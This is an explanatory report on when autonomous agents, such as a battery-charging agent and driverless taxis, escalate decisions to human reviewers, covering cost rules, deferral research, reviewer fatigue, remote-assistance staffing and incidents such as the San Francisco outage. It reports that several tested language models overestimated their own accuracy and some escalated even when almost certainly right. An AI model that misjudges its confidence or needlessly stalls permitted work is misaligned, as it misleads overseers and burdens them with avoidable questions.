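Suppose an agent detects an unusual temperature and proposes to halve the current and keep charging. We assume a 1% chance that this is wrong, a 60% chance that a reviewer would correct it in time, a loss of $200,000 if a fire spreads to other cars, and a review cost of $5. If we ignore wrongly blocked actions for now (r = 0), the expected benefit of asking is 0.01 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $1,200.

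On an overnight charger, a few more minutes at the present current might cause an expected $50 of harm. Asking would cost $55 in total, so the agent should ask. On a fast charger with failing cooling, the same wait might cause $5,000 of harm. Asking would cost $5,005, so the agent should halve the current immediately and report it afterwards. With these figures, the agent should act without asking when the expected harm from waiting exceeds $1,195.

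The argument for asking is even weaker in the fast case than this suggests, because q also falls when the reviewer has less time. A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors when given ten minutes may correct hardly any when given one minute.

By the same rule, reviewing each of the depot's 480 current settings an hour isn't worthwhile, because it would cost $2,400 an hour and almost none of the settings could cause a large loss.

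Accounting for wrongly blocked actions can greatly change when an agent should ask for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for a language model that can pass a task to a stronger model. After finishing its work, the weaker model should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ is the cost of escalating, and L is the loss from a wrong answer. With q = 0.6 and γ = $55, it would escalate only if its chance of being right were below about 60%. The battery rule, by contrast, recommends asking even when the agent is 99% likely to be right.

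The two results differ because Shaikh's stronger model replaces the original answer, and a wrong replacement counts as much as any other error. In the battery rule, that would mean r = 0.4 and B = $200,000, which adds $79,200 to the cost of asking. For a parked car, a wrong refusal may only delay departure. If B is $50, the same reviewer adds about $20. It is therefore worth asking a fallible supervisor about charging as long as the supervisor's mistakes mostly leave cars uncharged.

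### The agent's estimate of its own error

The value of p is the hardest number to obtain. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They used a simpler cost rule that assumes the human is always right. Under this rule, a model should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost.

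When the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models differed widely in how readily they escalated. One escalated half the time at an accuracy of 53%. For two others, the fitted accuracy for escalating half the time was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when a prediction was almost certainly right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted these differences. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

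Training one model to work through the costs step by step largely fixed its arithmetic. It then made almost perfect escalation decisions as long as the prompt contained an accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up a number, and its score fell to about 84%. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but an operator would have to test that before relying on it.

Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that better calibration matters more than a cleverer escalation rule. In a well-calibrated agent, actions rated 99% likely to be right turn out right 99% of the time. The depot has almost no failing cells to check the agent's calibration against, so low stated confidence should be able to trigger a question to a human, but high confidence should never cancel a question that another trigger has raised.

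### Stopping first and asking afterwards

An agent can enter a safe state and then ask a human, so it doesn't have to choose between acting alone and waiting while the fault develops. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) starts from an example of this approach, the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships. Under the draft, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator, who can override it at any time. The ship may not change its voyage plan without approval.

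Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which operators needed more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simple scenarios. Until the operator takes over, their system chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a pre-approved set or holds position. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes and in a live run. The equivalent set for a parked car could contain just two actions, lowering the current or stopping charging while keeping the cooling on.

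The next table extends the earlier example. The assumed cost of stopping a parked car and waiting for an answer is $70 in total. Stopping on a motorway has an assumed 1% chance of causing a $1 million collision, an expected cost of $10,000. The figures are expected totals and include the $800 that remains because the reviewer misses 40% of errors.

| Situation | Act without asking | Ask while the present state continues | Stop first, then ask |
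|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fault, overnight charger | $2,000 | $855 | $875 |
| Fast fault, fast charger | $2,000 | $5,805 | $875 |
| Fast fault, motorway | $2,000 | $5,805 | $10,805 |

Stopping first costs $20 more than asking first if the fault is slow, but saves almost $5,000 if it is fast. Nobody knows at the start which kind of fault it is, so stopping first is the sensible default for a parked car. It also gives the reviewer more time, and if that raised q from 0.6 to 0.9, the total would fall from $875 to $275.

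Stopping the charge can also improve the evidence. Once the charging current is zero, a cell that keeps losing voltage relative to its neighbours is more likely to have an internal leak. The supervisor could therefore wait an hour before deciding, provided the cell isn't heating itself.

If the cell keeps heating, waiting in the "safe" state may still cause thousands of dollars of damage, so the agent should follow an emergency plan that people approved in advance.

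Stopping on the road can itself be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) considers a remotely driven car that loses its connection and simply brakes. If a human driver is following, a rear-end collision is highly likely even at ordinary rates of braking. A battery agent on a motorway should therefore reduce power and head for the nearest safe place to stop, if the battery allows it.

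*ARC-2* (2026), a framework for governing autonomous systems, treats the decision to stop as a risk decision like the decision to continue. It uses three categories from the standard IEC 60204-1, which translate fairly naturally to a battery:

| Category | Meaning in the standard | Possible battery equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Open the contactors under load |
| 1 | Stop under control, then remove power | Ramp the current to zero, then open the contactors |
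| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Set the charging current to zero and keep the cooling running |

Category 0 suits an external short circuit. For an overheating pack whose cooling needs battery power, Category 2 is better.

The rule also has to cover what happens when no one answers, and the agent must never treat silence as approval. *ARC-2* requires a time limit for the human's response and, if no qualified person answers, a fallback that ends in a controlled stop. At the depot, car 17 would stay off charge.

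*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of fallbacks that starts with a safe stop and ends with a request for human control. It also requires developers to report how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but not useful.

### Thousands of false alarms for a few real faults

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose a manufacturer monitors 100,000 vehicles, and five of them a year develop a true precursor of thermal runaway. The detector catches 90% of these and raises one false alarm per 10,000 vehicle-days. These are assumed figures:

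- True alarms: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 a year
- False alarms: 100,000 × 365 / 10,000 = 3,650 a year

Only one alarm in about 812 is real. The forty-car depot would see a false alarm roughly once every 250 days, which is manageable. The manufacturer's central team would see ten false alarms a day and a real fault about once every 81 days.

Catching all five precursors would barely raise the share of true alarms, to one in 731. Reducing false alarms tenfold would raise it to one in 82. A second test that kept 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones would do more, leaving about four true and 37 false alarms each year. But it would also discard a true alarm about once every two years, and these figures hold only if its errors are independent of the first detector's.

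Asking can be worthwhile even when few alarms are real. Here the chance that carrying on is wrong is 4.5 out of 3,654.5, or 0.12%. With the earlier values for L and q, stopping and asking brings a benefit of about $148 per alarm and costs $75. The benefit would no longer cover the cost if the reviewers' success rate fell below about 30%, which may well happen after they have seen 800 false alarms in a row.

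Real cost data point to a similar trade-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*, trained detectors on charging records from 347 cars. They removed the data from around each failure, so a detector had to find problems at least days ahead. To choose the threshold, they minimised the expected cost per vehicle:

cost = p(1 − TP)·C_fault + [p·TP + (1 − p)·FP]·C_inspection

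Here p is the fault rate, TP is the share of faulty cars that the detector flags, and FP is the share of healthy cars that it flags. Estimates from Chinese industry data put the fault rate at 0.038–0.075%, the cost of a fault at 1–5 million yuan and the cost of an inspection at 8,000–55,000 yuan.

The cheapest setting for the paper's best detector caught only about half the faults. Catching more would have meant inspecting too many healthy cars. At the midpoints of the paper's cost ranges, inspection pays for itself only if at least 1.05% of flagged cars (about one in 95) are faulty. This assumes that every inspection of a faulty car prevents the loss. If inspectors succeeded only 60% of the time, the share would have to be at least 1.75%.

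The average cost per vehicle was 850 yuan a year with the best detector and 1,690 yuan with a simple check of variation in the readings. Inspecting no cars would cost about 1,695 yuan by the same formula, so the simple check saved almost nothing. These costs cover only direct losses, so an operator who also counts injuries would choose a more sensitive threshold and accept more false alarms.

### Classifiers that decline to answer

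Researchers have studied the same problem in classification for decades under the name "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to give a label. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the standard rule, which dates from Chow's work in 1970. With two possible labels and a rejection cost c, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the classifier answers only if one label has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, for example, that probability must be above 80%.

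This version gives both kinds of error the same cost, so a battery classifier would need a stricter threshold for "healthy" than for "faulty".

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A car is ambiguous if its readings fit both a faulty sensor and a short circuit. A car with a new cell chemistry is novel, because the classifier has little or no relevant training data. A probability threshold works better for ambiguity than for novelty, which needs a separate test because a classifier can be confidently wrong about something unlike anything in its training data.

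In learning to defer, the decision to ask also depends on how likely the human is to be right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule that a classifier should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on the case as the classifier's most probable label. If the agent is 90% sure about a battery, it should defer to an engineer who is right 95% of the time on such cases, but not to a supervisor who is right 80% of the time. The rule doesn't account for the severity of different errors or the drawbacks of asking, so a battery operator would have to add both.

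It also needs examples of the expert's decisions on similar cases, and it usually assumes that the expert's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose ability to clear healthy cases fell by 11 percentage points during the morning. Their own system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and adjusts its deferrals. It did better than the standard method in tests with simulated experts, some of which were given accuracy curves from real annotators. A depot would struggle to provide that feedback, because it may never find out whether a cell that the supervisor took off charge would have failed.

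### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction is attractive because it comes with a mathematical guarantee and works with almost any model. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, explain how to use it to decide when to abstain. For a battery, the steps would be:

1. Engineers collect past charges that they have labelled healthy or faulty.
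2. A score measures how unusual each charge is for its label.
3. For a new charge, the software tries both labels and calculates what share of the examples are at least as unusual.
4. It keeps every label for which this share exceeds a chosen error rate, ε.

The agent acts if the result contains exactly one label. It asks a person if the result contains both labels, which indicates an ambiguous case, or neither, which indicates a novel one. With ε = 5%, the result contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

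The 5% limit on errors applies to all the software's results, but the error rate can be higher among the single-label results on which the agent acts. Suppose the software checks 1,000 charges and returns both labels for 600 and one label for 400. The guarantee allows for 50 errors. A result with both labels always includes the correct one, so all 50 errors could fall among the 400 single labels, an error rate of 12.5%.

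A low error rate doesn't show that software can detect rare faults. If five charges in 100,000 are faulty, software that labels every charge healthy is wrong only 0.005% of the time, so it would meet a 5% error limit while missing every fault.

Calibrating on the faults alone avoids this. Suppose engineers have 19 records of true precursors, each with a danger score, and set the alarm threshold at the lowest score. If the next precursor comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it scores below all the others, and so triggers no alarm, is at most 5%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) applies this kind of method to a driver alert system and a robot gripper, and reports that the limits on missed alarms held with only tens of failure examples. These limits do not cover false alarms, which could be numerous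 if one of the 19 precursors looked almost healthy.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Battery data fail this condition as batteries age, when the weather changes and when a manufacturer changes supplier. Successive readings from one car aren't independent either. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lists similar difficulties in robotics, along with the problem that the correct answer is only sometimes available.

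An agent can break the guarantee through its own actions. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes a robot whose new route changes how people walk around it, which invalidates the earlier calibration. Similarly, a charging agent that lowers the current in suspect cells changes the voltages and temperatures that its detector was calibrated on.

Finally, the guarantee holds only on average, so a 5% limit on missed faults could still allow a 30% miss rate on freezing mornings if those are rare. An operator who wants the limit to hold in cold weather would need to calibrate for it separately, which probably takes more winter faults than the operator has on record.

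### A simulation of too many questions

The cost rule treats each question separately, but answering one question may make the reviewer less reliable on the next. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a deferral method that accounts for this by tracking how many cases the human has already handled. The human in this study was also simulated.

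In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applied the idea to coding agents, using a simulation with 125 proposed actions such as deleting files or deploying a program. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those at or above a threshold. When the simulation left out reviewer fatigue, the optimal policy was to escalate almost everything.

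Turan then assumed that a reviewer's reliability falls after C reviews:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews, half of them at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards. The simulation compared different escalation rates:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
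|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating every action let more danger through than escalating about two thirds to three quarters of them. Beyond that range, the extra questions did more harm by tiring the simulated reviewer than they did good.

This result follows from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and isn't a finding about people. The curve leaves out recovery after breaks and the mistakes a real reviewer would make even when fresh. The percentages also don't apply to batteries, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, compared with one in 812 alarms in the fleet example. How q changes with the number of alarms still matters for batteries, because the case for asking a human depends on it.

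### Measurements a human study would need

Turan proposes replacing the assumed curve with one measured on real reviewers. For battery alarms, a study would have to vary the number of alarms per shift and measure at least:

- the share of wrong actions that reviewers correct before the deadline, which gives q
- the share of good actions that they block, which gives r
- how both change with the hours worked and the number of recent false alarms, and how far they recover after a break
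- how often qualified engineers disagree about the right answer when they have plenty of time

Disagreement among reviewers matters because some alarms may have no clear correct answer. In Turan's data, three language models simulating reviewers in different roles agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

Real faults are too rare to supply the test cases. A study needs about 92 true faults for each workload to measure a q of about 60% to within ten percentage points, according to the standard error formula in *Physical AI* (2026). The fleet of 100,000 cars would take about 20 years to produce that many. Researchers would have to insert recorded or simulated faults among ordinary alarms. If one alarm in ten were an inserted fault, reviewers would soon expect to find them, and the study would probably overestimate how well people do when the real rate is one in 812.

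## Operator channels and staffing

An agent's question helps only if it reaches someone who is free to answer, can see enough to judge the case and has the power to change what the vehicle does. Public records of such exchanges exist for driverless taxis but not for battery agents, so the evidence on staffing comes from the taxis, whose remote staff answer questions about roads and traffic.

Most of that record dates from 2026. In February, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the replies.

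### From the car to a person and back

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that keeps driving itself. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), staff supply information to driverless trucks much as a dispatcher would, and a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes the exchange in more detail:

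1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The assistant reviews the case and enters an answer. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is occupied or clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the answer against its current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.
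5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The car keeps control throughout. According to Waymo, it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant has replied.

Companies differ in what they show the remote assistant. Motional's cars stop and send a description of the situation with a proposed plan, and its staff can use the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's tool presents what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and what the car plans to do. Showing the plan is important because someone who sees only a picture of the road may answer the wrong question. A bare "temperature warning" for car 17 would be just as unhelpful. The supervisor would need the recent voltages and temperatures of the odd cell and its neighbours, the agent's proposed action, and what the agent will do if nobody replies.

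The companies also give their staff different powers. The table combines their letters with the delays that they reported to Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff can do | If the link fails or nobody answers | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve one that the car proposes | Not described in its letter | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
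| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops | 300 ms to the staff; 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car comes to a safe state | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or nudge the car; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not described in its letter | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; nudge a stopped car at 2 mph, a tool it has used only in training | The car drives on until it can pull over | 150 ms in the US; 250 ms from abroad |
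| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | The car can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |

According to May Mobility's letter, its system blocks expired commands, a safeguard that would also work well for batteries. If the supervisor approves a restart of car 17 at 2:15 and the command gets through only at 2:40, the cell may have warmed in the meantime. The approval should lapse after a minute or two, or as soon as the readings change.

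### Delay and staffing

Markey's office is concerned about the delays in the last column. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo replies that remote assistance is much less sensitive to delay because the car avoids collisions on its own.

Waymo has the stronger argument, at least for ordinary requests. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Waymo gives the average time from a request to an answer only as "a matter of seconds". In ten seconds, the same car would travel 139 metres. The time a person takes to become free, look and decide therefore matters far more than the time the signal takes to cross the Pacific. Markey also asked for the worst-case time before a human begins to respond, but none of the published letters includes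 it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one for every 43 cars, close to the depot's one supervisor for forty. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines. A specialist team in the United States handles more complex cases, such as collisions and calls from the police. These figures date from February 2026, when Waymo operated in six cities. By August it operated in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio may have changed.

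All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help, but Waymo's figures give an upper limit on the time its staff spend helping each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so staff could spend at most 106 seconds per ride on average. The real amount must be lower, because assistants also wait between requests and deal with collisions.

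A shared pool can cope with 43 cars per person as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. If one assistant is busy, another is usually free. The depot's lone supervisor has no backup, so if two unrelated alarms come within five minutes, one has to wait. The pool loses its advantage when a single cause affects hundreds of cars at once.

Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The first two options add staff capacity, while the third limits the demand for help. Zoox has to reduce the number of robotaxis early, because a car that is already stuck needs help before it can leave the road.

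### Who is driving when a person answers

The companies argue that their staff advise the software, which does the driving. They say a vehicle that can stop safely without help doesn't depend on a fast connection, and one that rejects unsafe suggestions is protected against staff mistakes. Aurora also cites security, since an intruder can't use remote steering or braking if the truck doesn't have them.

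In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a person can do part of the driving without touching any controls. If the car can't tell whether a light is red and an assistant supplies the colour, the assistant has done something that drivers do. Waymo described such information as just one more input, but Koopman points out that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many to a modern car's computer. In Koopman's view, the car arguably drops for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, the grade of automation that needs constant human supervision, and what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together.

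The label affects licensing and liability more than the car's immediate behaviour. But Koopman's example shows a weakness in the companies' safety argument. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it can't as easily check what it's told about the colour of a traffic light if it asked because its sensors couldn't determine the colour. The ability to reject advice therefore gives the least protection when the car most needs human help. Markey's office cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

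A battery agent would have the same problem. A fixed limit can block a supervisor's command to charge car 17 at 2C, but if the supervisor says that the warm reading comes from a faulty sensor, the agent has little basis for disagreeing. Answers like this need a second source of evidence, such as another sensor or a test with the current switched off.

Limited powers can also leave staff unable to help. In March 2026 a Waymo car stopped sideways across a street in Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car, waited about 30 seconds for access, and then needed nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car away. The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. Waymo's 2 mph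 nudge is meant to move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. Tesla's direct control might have been useful here, but it also gives an intruder something worth attacking.

### The San Francisco outage of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission the most detailed account of what its cars did. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area.

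Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases, a car first sent an assistant a request to confirm that it could proceed, then waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages.

The day went as follows:

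- Around noon, the first signals failed. Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to its depots because its own buildings had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for them.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and began to park or recall the fleet.
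- The next day, service resumed except where the power was still out.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least 120 seconds that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. For the rest, Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

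Some of the 1,593 stops had causes other than dark signals. Waymo's count may include delays caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary traffic, and the company argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. KQED and San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) both describe more than 1,500 robotaxis, but 829 cars made the 1,593 stops, an average of nearly two each.

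According to the city, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California rule that took effect in July 2026 requires an answer within 30 seconds.

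Soon after the outage, Smith considered three explanations for the jams in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars had lost their wireless connection, they had rejected every suggestion from the staff, or Waymo had no good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Waymo later blamed the backlog, which supports a version of the third explanation. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival can then waste effort, because a car with permission to go may still be stuck behind one without it.

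The outage exposed a gap in the fallback plans. Waymo's cars can pull over if they lose contact with staff, but a car waiting in a long queue for a staff member's answer still has a working connection, so it may stay where it is. A battery agent should therefore limit how long it waits for an answer, as well as check its connection.

Waymo has since made several changes:

- Its cars receive information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark intersections with fewer confirmation requests.
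- Waymo has a system for marking an area as blacked out.
- A sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert.
- Waymo has set up a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.
- It has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but declined to give numbers.

The first change is probably the most valuable, because it removes questions instead of answering them faster. The alert should also help, because about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service, which was the only human action that could relieve the whole fleet. None of the changes, as Waymo describes them, sets a limit on how long a car may wait in an intersection.

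### How a queue forms

The time needed to clear a burst of requests is roughly:

time = requests × time per answer / free staff

If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment, with all 70 assistants free and each answer taking 30 seconds, clearing the queue would have taken 829 × 30 / 70 = 355 seconds, or about six minutes. The assistants would have answered 70 cars every 30 seconds, so only 210 cars would have had an answer in less than two minutes. The other 619 would have stood still long enough to meet the commission's 120-second threshold.

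The assistants also had cars in other cities to look after. If just 20 assistants had been free, the queue would have taken almost 21 minutes to clear.

In a real outage the requests keep coming, because a car that crosses one dark intersection soon reaches another. Suppose each of the 829 cars sends a new request five minutes after its last answer. Seventy assistants can give 140 answers a minute, and the average wait settles at about 25 seconds. Thirty-five can give only 70 a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 11.8 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, half a minute being served, and more than six minutes in the queue, which is about 15 times the wait with 70 assistants.

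A good average response time is a poor predictor of response times in an emergency. A system running close to its capacity can answer in seconds for months, until a modest increase in requests causes waits of several minutes.

### The same alarm in every battery

A shared battery alarm would create a longer queue than the dark signals did, because each case takes longer to judge. If a faulty software update made all forty cars at the depot report a hot cell, the supervisor would need 200 minutes to review them at five minutes each. If only car 17 had a real fault and its alarm looked like the others, it would wait an average of 98 minutes for review.

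Even a team of seventy would need about an hour to handle 829 such alarms, assuming all of them could interpret battery data. Waymo certifies its assistants by type of request, and an assistant who is good at routing a car around a parked lorry may not know what a lagging cell voltage means.

Operators can avoid much of this queue by installing an update on four of the forty cars first, so that an error creates twenty minutes of work instead of more than three hours. Software can also group alarms that began just after the same update and present them as a single question, but one answer could then dismiss the real fault along with the false ones. A group answer should therefore cover only cars whose other readings look normal, which would leave car 17, with its lagging voltage, for separate review.

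A heatwave is harder because some of the alarms may be justified. High temperatures push many packs towards a fixed limit on the same afternoon and make the cooling work harder. Comparing each cell with its neighbours and each car with the rest of the fleet helps, because hot weather warms them all but a failing cell should still stand out. The supervisor can then start with the outliers instead of the oldest alarm.

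Parked cars can stop charging until an operator reviews their alarms. On the road, the same rule could repeat the problems of the San Francisco outage if hundreds of cars reduced power and looked for a place to stop at the same time. An operator would need to bring them in by order of risk and send some to places away from the main routes.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in the gridlock after a fireworks display. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. This was a milder version of a shared battery problem, since the batteries were empty rather than defective. But remote advice cannot move a car without power, so such cars must wait for a tow truck, which takes much longer than waiting for a remote operator.

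### Who receives a battery warning

Ordinary electric cars already have several channels for battery trouble, each with a different person at the end.

The most direct channel is an alert to the owner, on the dashboard or by phone. The owner can unplug the car, move it away from a building or call for help, but usually can't see the cell data. The recalls showed that not every car gives this alert, and it may achieve nothing if the owner is asleep. In a driverless fleet, the alert has to go to the depot.

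In August 2024, after an electric Mercedes burned in an underground car park in Incheon, Hyundai and Kia described a service in which the battery management system (BMS) checks the battery even while the car is parked. If it finds signs of trouble, it sends data to a remote support centre, and the owner receives a text message advising an inspection or emergency assistance. The centre's staff could stop a charge themselves if they had permission to send commands to the BMS. Otherwise, they have to reach the owner.

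The charging network operator has less information but can act quickly. Under version 1.6 of the Open Charge Point Protocol, the operator can set a charging profile or end the session with a remote stop command. Version 2.0.1 keeps both functions, and the Open Charge Alliance released version 2.1 in January 2025. The station can report its own faults but not the state of a cell, so the operator can stop car 17's charge but can't tell whether the cell is still heating up. The station's "accepted" reply confirms only that it will try to carry out the command, so the operator should then check that the measured current has fallen.

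South Korea's fire-safety plan of September 2024 proposed a common definition of dangerous battery states and a pilot, planned for 2025, of automatic alerts. A car in a dangerous state would alert the fire service directly if its owner had agreed to share the data, so the fire service would not have to wait for a call from the owner or a support centre. These alerts are most useful after thermal runaway has begun.

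The fire service can't act on every early warning. In the earlier example of 100,000 cars, the detector raised ten false alarms a day. Sending a fire engine to each one would soon make the crews doubt the system. A milder warning should go to the maker or the depot, and only a strong sign of thermal runaway should go straight to the fire service. The message needs to include the car's location, which floor it is on and whether it is plugged in.

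### The Victorian Big Battery fire

All of these channels fail if the battery stops sending data and nobody treats the missing data as a warning. The clearest example comes from a stationary grid battery in Australia. On 30 July 2021, during commissioning of the Victorian Big Battery, a fire started in one of its large battery units, a Tesla Megapack, and spread to the unit next to it.

Staff no longer needed the first Megapack for the tests, so they had used a key lock to switch it to an offline service mode. Energy Safe Victoria's *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021) found that they had operated the lock correctly. But turning the lock shut down the monitoring data, the cooling and the battery protection, including a controller that could have fired a fuse to disconnect the faulty section. The control facility received no alarms.

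The Tesla Megapack had been running for only 13 hours, but testing its link to the control system took 24 hours, according to RenewEconomy's *Australia's biggest battery given all clear after Tesla Megapack fire investigation*. The testing period was later cut to one hour. Tesla also changed its firmware and monitoring so that operators could detect such faults more easily.

Control room staff had no chance to intervene. The switch had also disabled the automatic protection that should have acted in their place. One key could disable both safeguards, although they looked separate.

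Something similar could happen to car 17 if the supervisor shuts it down completely as a precaution. If that also turns off the BMS's data link and the cooling, the most suspect battery in the depot will be the only one not being monitored. A safe state for a suspect battery therefore has to keep the measurements running, on backup power if necessary.

The screen should also distinguish "no alarm" from "no data". A simple method is a heartbeat, a short message that the car sends at a fixed interval. If a car reports every ten seconds and misses three messages, the supervisor gets an alert after half a minute. Waymo's cars look for a place to stop when they lose their connection, but losing the data at the Victorian battery triggered no response.

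### What happens to an answer afterwards

An operator's answer can end with the case or shape many later decisions. It may return to the agent in three forms:

| Form | Example at the depot | How far a mistake can spread |
|---|---|---|
| One-time answer | The supervisor lets car 17 resume charging | One car, until someone stops it |
| Changed limit | The engineer raises the alarm threshold from a three-degree difference to five | Every car with that setting, as soon as it takes effect |
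| Training data | The engineer labels car 17's reading as a sensor fault | Every car that receives the retrained model, perhaps weeks later |

The effects of a one-time answer are the easiest to contain. However, the agent may ask the same question again the next night, and a tired supervisor may want to stop it from asking. Raising the threshold for questions does that, but it also stops questions about the other 39 cars.

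Waymo's response to the outage belongs mainly in the second row. Marking an area as blacked out can replace hundreds of individual confirmations, but if someone marks the wrong area or forgets to remove the mark, every car there receives the same false information. Settings like this should expire unless a person renews them. The agent could apply a stricter battery limit immediately, but a looser one would need a second person's approval and a trial on a few cars.

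Training can bring larger benefits. Motional's letter says that plans reviewed by its staff can become high-confidence training data for the whole fleet. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% as the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. The drop is encouraging, although it doesn't show how far the total number of requests has fallen.

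A driving company often finds out within seconds whether an operator's answer worked, because the car either gets past the obstacle or doesn't, whereas a battery label may stay wrong for months. The earlier fleet example had 4.5 true alarms a year among thousands of false ones. If reviewers recognised 60% of the true ones, they would label the other 1.8 as healthy. The next model would then train on data in which 40% of the detected faults were mislabelled, and it might stop raising alarms for those cases. The faults that the detector missed would not appear in the reviewers' labels.

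Labels that supervisors give during a crisis are especially poor training data. A supervisor with forty alarms to clear may approve the last ten after a glance, but the database would still record them as human-reviewed. Operators should keep such labels out of training until an engineer has checked the full readings or a workshop has opened the battery. They should also record who gave each label and which model versions were trained on it, so that after a fire they can find other cars with the same mistake.

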